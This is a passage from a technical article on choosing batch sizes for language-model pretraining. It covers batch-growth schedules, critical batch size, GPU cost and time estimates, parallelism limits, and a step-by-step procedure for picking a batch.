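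$$t^{-s}+\eta\sigma^2\int_0^t\frac{(t-\tau+1)^{-(2-1/p)}}{B(\tau)}\,d\tau$$

The first term is what the model has yet to learn, and a smaller s means a harder task. The second term adds up the gradient noise from every earlier time τ. Here σ² is the noise variance in the data, and p sets how quickly the input variance falls from one direction to the next. Noise fades over time, so the noise from small early batches has little effect by the end of training. Small batches also allow more steps, which reduces the first term.

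The best schedule depends on the difficulty of the task. If s is above 1 − 1/p, the batch should grow throughout training. Otherwise, it should stay at the smallest practical size and grow only near the end. Zhang and colleagues found that the critical batch size stays at one in this second case. The share of steps spent in the growth phase shrinks slowly toward zero as the data increases. With s = 0.4, p = 2 and a billion examples, that share is still about a quarter, ignoring constant factors.

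Wang and colleagues observed what they call fast catch-up in language models. After a run switched to a large batch, its loss soon matched that of a run that had used the large batch from the start, compared at the same step. Suppose a run takes 100,000 steps with 1 million tokens each and then 50,000 with 4 million each. It processes 300 billion tokens, while a run with a constant batch of 4 million would process 600 billion over the same number of steps. If the first run has caught up by then, it has reached the same loss with half the data.

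The team tested this with dense and mixture-of-experts models of up to 1.1 billion parameters and up to 1 trillion tokens. In every setting, switching late gave a lower loss than switching early or keeping the batch constant. But switching late makes the run longer. On 400 billion tokens, going from 1 to 4 million tokens per batch takes 340,000 steps if the switch comes after 80% of the data, and 160,000 if it comes after 20%. The results don't conflict with the OLMo experiment, whose second doubling came after 83% of the pretraining tokens.

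### Schedules that follow the noise

Some methods choose the batch size during training instead of following a preset schedule. Naganuma and colleagues based theirs on noise scales designed for the Signum and Muon optimizers. On a Llama model with 160 million parameters, their method matched the validation loss of constant-batch runs in up to 66% fewer steps.

Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, use the distance between the current parameters and their starting values. Optimization theory often assumes a fixed upper limit on gradient variance, but they let the limit grow with this distance, d:

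$$\text{variance}\le c\,d^{\,a}+v_0$$

To estimate the constants, they moved the parameters of untrained models in random directions and measured the variance of the gradient. The exponent a was 0.98 for a model with 100 million parameters, 1.38 for 600 million and 1.49 for 1 billion. Their method multiplies the starting batch by 1 + (c/v₀)dᵃ, rounded up to a power of two. This keeps the estimated variance of the batch gradient at or below its initial level. The rounding makes the batch double as soon as the parameters move at all. The learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size.

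They compared this with two constant batches at about 20 tokens per parameter. Each cell gives the validation loss and the number of steps:

| Parameters | Small constant batch | Large constant batch | Growing batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.461 (30,518) | 3.514 (1,908) | 3.435 (2,673) |
| 600 million | 2.919 (183,106) | 2.871 (11,444) | 2.848 (14,824) |
| 1 billion | 2.685 (152,588) | 2.670 (4,769) | 2.633 (8,015) |

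Growing the batch gave the lowest loss for every model, by a margin larger than the variation between three repeated runs. It took 5% to 9% as many steps as the small batch, but always more steps than the large batch.

However, the two constant batches were far apart, at 65,536 and 1.05 million tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 131,072 and 4.2 million for the largest. Step Law puts the best constant batch for these two runs at about 330,000 and 440,000 tokens, and all four batches differ from those values by more than a factor of three. Fazla and colleagues also tuned the learning rate only for the small batch and scaled it for the others. A well-tuned constant batch between the two extremes might have closed much of the gap. Compared with the small batch, training time fell by about 40%, 28% and 20% for the three models, much less than the number of steps did.

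## What does a larger batch cost, and what time does it save?

The 2018 curve turns into a cost estimate once its two constants have values. Suppose that the target loss takes at least 100 billion tokens (D_min) and that the critical batch size is 4 million. With B in millions of tokens, a run then needs

$$D=100\left(1+\frac{B}{4}\right)\text{ billion tokens},\qquad S=25{,}000\left(1+\frac{4}{B}\right)\text{ steps}$$

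Increasing the batch size from 1 million to 4 million tokens reduces training from 125,000 steps to 50,000, but raises the total number of tokens processed from 125 billion to 200 billion. Training takes at least 25,000 steps at any batch size.

### From tokens to hours and dollars

Hours and dollars require four more assumptions:

- The model has 8 billion parameters, all active, so each token takes 48 billion operations.
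- Each GPU is an Nvidia H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, or 30 million tokens per hour. Its peak is 989 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic, and *LLM training*, a set of technical notes, assumes that training reaches 40% of it. Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, gives 35% to 45% as typical for large runs.
- An hour on one GPU costs $2.35, the price of a one-year contract in March 2026 according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.
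- Each GPU processes 8,000 tokens per step, so a step takes 0.96 seconds at every batch size, and a larger batch uses more GPUs.

| Tokens per batch | Training tokens | Steps | Operations | GPUs | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 125 billion | 125,000 | 6.0 × 10²¹ | 125 | 33.3 | $9,800 |
| 2 million | 150 billion | 75,000 | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 250 | 20.0 | $11,800 |
| 4 million | 200 billion | 50,000 | 9.6 × 10²¹ | 500 | 13.3 | $15,700 |
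| 8 million | 300 billion | 37,500 | 1.4 × 10²² | 1,000 | 10.0 | $23,500 |
| 16 million | 500 billion | 31,250 | 2.4 × 10²² | 2,000 | 8.3 | $39,200 |

Doubling the batch from 1 to 2 million tokens saves 13 hours at about $150 per hour saved. The next three doublings cost about $590, $2,350 and $9,400 per hour saved, so each hour costs about four times as much as it did at the previous doubling. No batch size can shorten this run below 6.7 hours.

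The critical batch size is the least certain input. For 100 billion tokens, the law of Bergsma and colleagues gives 11.7 million instead of 4 million. A batch of 4 million would then need only 134 billion tokens, and the run would take 9 hours and cost $10,500. GPU prices vary even more. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) lists on-demand rates from $2 to $12 an hour, so the 4-million run in the table could cost from $13,300 to $80,000, but the price doesn't affect the ratios between the rows.

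In the table, the larger batch saves time only because it uses more GPUs. A developer who already has 500 GPUs could split a 1-million-token batch across them, with 2,000 tokens on each. Training with this batch takes fewer tokens in total, so if the GPUs still ran at full speed, it would finish in 8.3 hours, compared with 13.3 hours for the 4-million-token batch on the same machines. The smaller batch remains faster as long as the GPUs keep more than 62.5% of their speed, which depends on how many tokens it takes to keep each GPU busy.

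### How many tokens does a GPU need?

In data-parallel training, the GPUs exchange gradients while they are still computing them, starting with the layers that finish first. The exchange costs no extra time if it takes less time than the computation. With N parameters and b tokens per GPU, computing the gradients takes about 4Nb operations. Averaging them moves about 4N bytes in and out of each GPU, because each number has two bytes and travels twice, once to form the sum and once to return the result. If C is the GPU's speed in operations per second and W is the network's speed in bytes per second, the exchange stays hidden when

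$$\frac{4N}{W}<\frac{4Nb}{C}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad b>\frac{C}{W}$$

Model size cancels out of the calculation. For an H100 with a peak of 990 trillion operations per second and a network that carries 400 billion bytes per second, the minimum is 2,475 tokens. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) rounds this to 2,500 and gives about 850 for TPUs, Google's training chips. *GPUs for LLMs* gives 5,625 for Nvidia's newer B200, which is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 but has the same network speed between servers. Faster chips therefore need larger batches unless the network gets faster too.

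The minimum applies to a whole step. A GPU that accumulates gradients over several rounds exchanges them only once, so the tokens from all the rounds count toward the minimum. Mixture-of-experts models need more tokens because they exchange gradients for all their parameters but use only some parameters for each token. If a tenth of the parameters are active, the minimum for pure data parallelism is ten times as high.

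Real systems can be far from these numbers, because both speeds are nominal. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second needs at least 1,000 tokens if the network runs at its full speed. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* simulates H100 clusters with an effective network speed, fitted to a 70-billion-parameter model, of only 40 billion bytes per second. At that speed, the same GPU needs at least 10,000 tokens, so the 8,000 assumed in the cost example is reasonable.

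*How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* uses the 2,500-token rule to explain why Llama 3 needed a batch of about 16 million tokens on 16,000 GPUs, or about 1,000 tokens per GPU. By the same rule, data parallelism alone would have required a batch of 40 million tokens. Meta could use the smaller batch because it also divided each copy of the model among many GPUs.

Memory sets another minimum. A GPU has to read the model's weights from its own memory before it can multiply them, and with too few tokens it spends more time reading than multiplying. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculate that an H100 can do about 299 multiplications with 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to move one byte. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × b matrix keeps it busy if

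$$\frac1M+\frac1K+\frac1b\le\frac{1}{299}$$

For the example weight matrices from Falcon-180B, a large open model, each GPU's share is 12,288 by 6,144, and b must be at least 320 tokens. A single sequence of 4,096 tokens is enough. In a mixture-of-experts model, however, each expert needs at least 320 tokens of its own.

### Using more GPUs without a larger batch

When the batch can't grow, developers can divide the model instead of the data. Tensor parallelism splits weight matrices across several GPUs, which work on the same tokens. The GPUs must combine their results after every one or two matrix multiplications, which is practical only over very fast connections. Expert parallelism places different experts on different GPUs and sends each token to the GPUs that hold its experts.

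Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a group of consecutive layers. The batch passes through in small portions called microbatches, and the later GPUs wait for the first portion to arrive. With p stages and m microbatches, the idle share of the time is

$$\frac{p-1}{p-1+m}$$

In a pipeline with eight stages, each stage is idle 47% of the time with eight microbatches and 10% with 64, so pipelining also works better with a large batch. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a newer schedule that removes the idle time if there are at least 2p − 1 microbatches, where p is the number of stages (15 microbatches in this example), but it uses about twice as much memory.

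Combining the methods reduces communication, because each method's traffic grows with the number of GPUs assigned to it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that if network traffic were the only concern, a cluster 16 times as large should have twice the data parallelism, twice the pipeline stages and four times the tensor parallelism. Only a small part of the extra parallel work would then have to come from the batch.

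Min simulated how much time this can save at a constant batch of 1,024 sequences, or 4.2 million tokens. One setup used the GPUs as efficiently as possible, and the other made each step as short as possible:

| Parameters | Efficient setup: GPUs | Seconds per step | Fast setup: GPUs | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 0.60 | 1,024 | 0.22 |
| 8 billion | 512 | 1.00 | 2,048 | 0.60 |
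| 32 billion | 2,048 | 1.95 | 8,192 | 0.70 |
| 70 billion | 4,096 | 2.10 | 32,768 | 0.56 |

For 8 billion parameters, the efficient setup processes 8,190 tokens per second on each GPU, close to the 8,333 in the cost example. The fast setup uses four times as many GPUs to make each step 1.67 times as fast. It would finish the example's training run, with its 4-million-token batch, in about 8.3 hours for $40,000. Using the same number of GPUs for a 16-million-token batch would take almost the same time and cost almost the same amount. The results are this close only because the example assumes a critical batch size of 4 million tokens. If it were 11.7 million, the larger batch would be much cheaper than the fast setup.

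These are projections from a model with a few fitted constants, and Min didn't measure the setups end to end. In the simulation, using more than 32,768 GPUs didn't further reduce step time for a language model with 70 billion parameters.

### The largest run that fits in a few months

A model's layers run one after another, and so do its steps, which puts a lower limit on training time. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, which explains the work of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, derives the limit from the delay in each matrix multiplication. A layer has two multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. With a delay of t_delay for each, one step takes at least 4 × layers × t_delay, however many GPUs there are. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run has 20N/B steps, so the largest model that can finish in time t_train has

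$$N_{\max}=\frac{t_{\text{train}}\,B}{80\times\text{layers}\times t_{\text{delay}}}$$

With a delay of 9 microseconds, 120 layers, a batch of 4 million tokens and three months of training, N_max is about 400 trillion parameters, and training a model that large takes 2 × 10³¹ operations. For the 8-billion-parameter example, which has 32 layers, the minimum time per step is 1.2 milliseconds, about 800 times less than the 0.96 seconds in the table, so delay hardly affects today's runs.

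Efficiency falls much earlier. As a cluster grows, each GPU gets a smaller piece of every multiplication, and moving the data eventually takes longer than the arithmetic. In a 2024 article, Epoch AI put this point at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations for a three-month run and expected the largest runs to reach it in around three years. Its figures for the largest run (5 × 10²⁵ operations) and for growth (four to five times a year) imply about four years.

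Both limits depend heavily on the batch size. The compute for a model trained at 20 tokens per parameter is proportional to N², and N_max is proportional to B, so doubling the batch quadruples the largest possible run. This holds only below the critical batch size, because a batch above that size also needs more tokens. With an unlimited batch, the hyperbola gives the same formula with B_crit in place of B. The critical batch size therefore limits how large a run can get in a fixed time, even with unlimited chips.

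The baseline estimate probably assumes too small a batch. It assumes that the batch grows only with the cube root of model size, and the worked calculation for the time limit uses a batch of 4 million tokens, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained with 100.6 million. When Epoch AI replaced the baseline with the data law of Zhang and colleagues, in which the batch grows faster, the training size at which efficiency starts to fall rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ operations. That law comes from far smaller runs, so the new figure is a very large extrapolation. If the critical batch size levels off, as the OLMo measurements suggest it might, the limit would be much lower.

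Developers can't avoid the problem by training for longer. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. It expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027. At one second per step, nine months allows 24 million steps, so a run on 45 trillion tokens needs a batch of at least 1.9 million tokens.

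### A smaller model can finish sooner

Developers can also trade compute for time by changing the model's size. A small model trained on more text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less. Bergsma and colleagues used their data law to study this choice and found that the smaller model can finish sooner, even when it takes more compute.

The reason is that the minimum number of steps is D_min/B_crit, and the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the data. Four times as much data therefore takes only about twice as many steps. If the time per step is proportional to model size, the shortest possible training time is proportional to

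$$N\times\frac{D_{\min}}{B_{\text{crit}}}\;\propto\;N\,D_{\min}^{0.538}$$

Training compute is 6ND, so model size N and the amount of data D affect it equally. Data affects training time much less than model size does, so minimizing training time favors smaller models trained on more data.

The result changes if larger models don't take longer per step, which would happen if developers could split them across more GPUs without losing speed. The shortest time then depends only on D_min^0.538, which favors larger models trained on less data.

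The next table applies both assumptions to a target loss of 2.6, using the refitted Chinchilla formula that Schaipp quotes and the critical batch sizes from Bergsma and colleagues' law. The last three columns give the shortest possible training time relative to the 714-million-parameter model, which reaches this loss with the least compute. The middle assumption, a step time proportional to N^0.3, roughly matches Min's efficient setups, where a model 47 times as large takes 3.5 times as long per step.

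| Parameters | Minimum tokens | Minimum operations | Minimum steps | Step time ∝ N | Step time ∝ N^0.3 | Same step time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 58 billion | 1.05 × 10²⁰ | 6,420 | 0.83 | 1.52 | 1.98 |
| 500 million | 25 billion | 0.74 × 10²⁰ | 4,050 | 0.87 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| 714 million | 16 billion | 0.71 × 10²⁰ | 3,250 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 billion | 7.8 billion | 0.93 × 10²⁰ | 2,170 | 1.87 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

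When step time is proportional to model size, the 2-billion-parameter model is slower and needs more compute, so there is no reason to train it. The 500-million-parameter model, with 50 tokens per parameter, is a better choice than the compute-optimal one when finishing sooner matters more than saving compute. If both use 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, twice the compute-optimal model's minimum, the 500-million-parameter model finishes 8% sooner. The 300-million-parameter model can be faster still, but only above about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly ten times the least compute that can reach this loss.

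With equal step times, the order reverses, and the small models are slower and more expensive. In the N^0.3 column, the largest model also comes out slightly ahead, but only if the developer has the extra GPUs. In Min's efficient setups, the 70-billion-parameter model uses 32 times as many GPUs as the smallest model. A small model is therefore a good way to save time when GPUs are scarce and each one holds a full copy of the model. A developer with plenty of GPUs and fast connections has less reason to choose a small model for its training speed, though it will still be cheaper to run afterward.

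### Deadlines when the data repeats

With fresh text, a larger batch always helps if the number of steps is fixed, because each step uses more data. In Min's experiments on repeated text, a larger batch did not always help. When a model trains on the same one billion tokens many times, a larger batch means it makes more passes over them in the same number of steps, so it starts overfitting sooner. Min measured deadlines in steps and gave each GPU the same number of sequences, so larger batches required more GPUs.

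For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a large batch on 64 GPUs gave the lowest loss with a deadline of about 8,000 steps. With about 32,000 steps, a smaller batch on only 16 GPUs did better. The underlying runs show the reversal:

- After 7,629 steps, a run with 64 sequences per batch had made two passes and had a validation loss of 3.217. A run with 512 sequences had reached 3.091 in only 5,722 steps.
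- After 30,518 steps, the run with 64 sequences had a loss of 3.020. The lowest loss that any run with 512 sequences reached was 3.030, after about 13,400 steps.
- The best runs with 128 and 256 sequences both took about 38,100 steps. The smaller batch made 20 passes and reached 2.979, and the larger one made 40 passes and reached only 3.019.

The last comparison is the clearest because the smaller batch gave a lower loss in the same number of steps with half the GPUs. The 0.040 gap is more than ten times the largest variation Min measured between separately drawn sets of text.

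Min also used an existing method, DiLoCo, to try to keep the advantages of small batches while using many GPUs. Each group of GPUs trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, here 32, before the groups combine their changes. Compared with ordinary training for the same number of steps, DiLoCo didn't consistently lower the validation loss, but it raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, by about 2 to 3 percentage points.

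At a large scale, small batches could make training for many passes over the same data impractically slow. Min extrapolated the results to a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of unique text. The best recipe would make 214 passes with 1,536 sequences per batch, which would take 340 million steps, or 22.6 years on 6,144 GPUs. The experiments stopped at 3 billion unique tokens, so Min offers the estimate only as an illustration. Still, it shows why a developer with a deadline might accept a larger batch, even where a smaller one would eventually give a better model.

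### Choosing a batch size

For a single pass over fresh text, these results suggest the following procedure.

1. Estimate the critical batch size for the planned number of training tokens. Merrill and colleagues found similar values for models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, so measurements on a small model can guide a larger one, provided that the small model trains on a comparable amount of data. The next step uses the 2018 definition, so a value based on a 20% threshold has to be converted first.

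2. Decide how many extra tokens the saved time is worth. In the 2018 theory, accepting a fraction w of extra tokens gives

$$B=w\,B_{\text{crit}},\qquad S=S_{\min}\left(1+\frac1w\right)$$

In the cost example, training on 10% more tokens than the minimum allows a batch of 400,000 tokens and takes 275,000 steps, while training on 50% more allows a batch of 2 million tokens and takes 75,000 steps.

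3. Measure throughput on the actual cluster. Time a few hundred steps at several batch sizes and multiply the time per step by the predicted number of steps. If the chosen batch leaves GPUs waiting, compare three options: using fewer GPUs, dividing the model among them, and enlarging the batch. On a fixed cluster, a larger batch saves time only if throughput rises by more than the number of tokens does.

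4. Retune the learning rate, weight decay and Adam's β₂ at the chosen batch size, and compare it with a batch half as large on the same number of tokens. If the larger batch loses more than the theory predicts even after tuning, the estimate of the critical batch size was too high, and the developer should return to the second step with a lower one.
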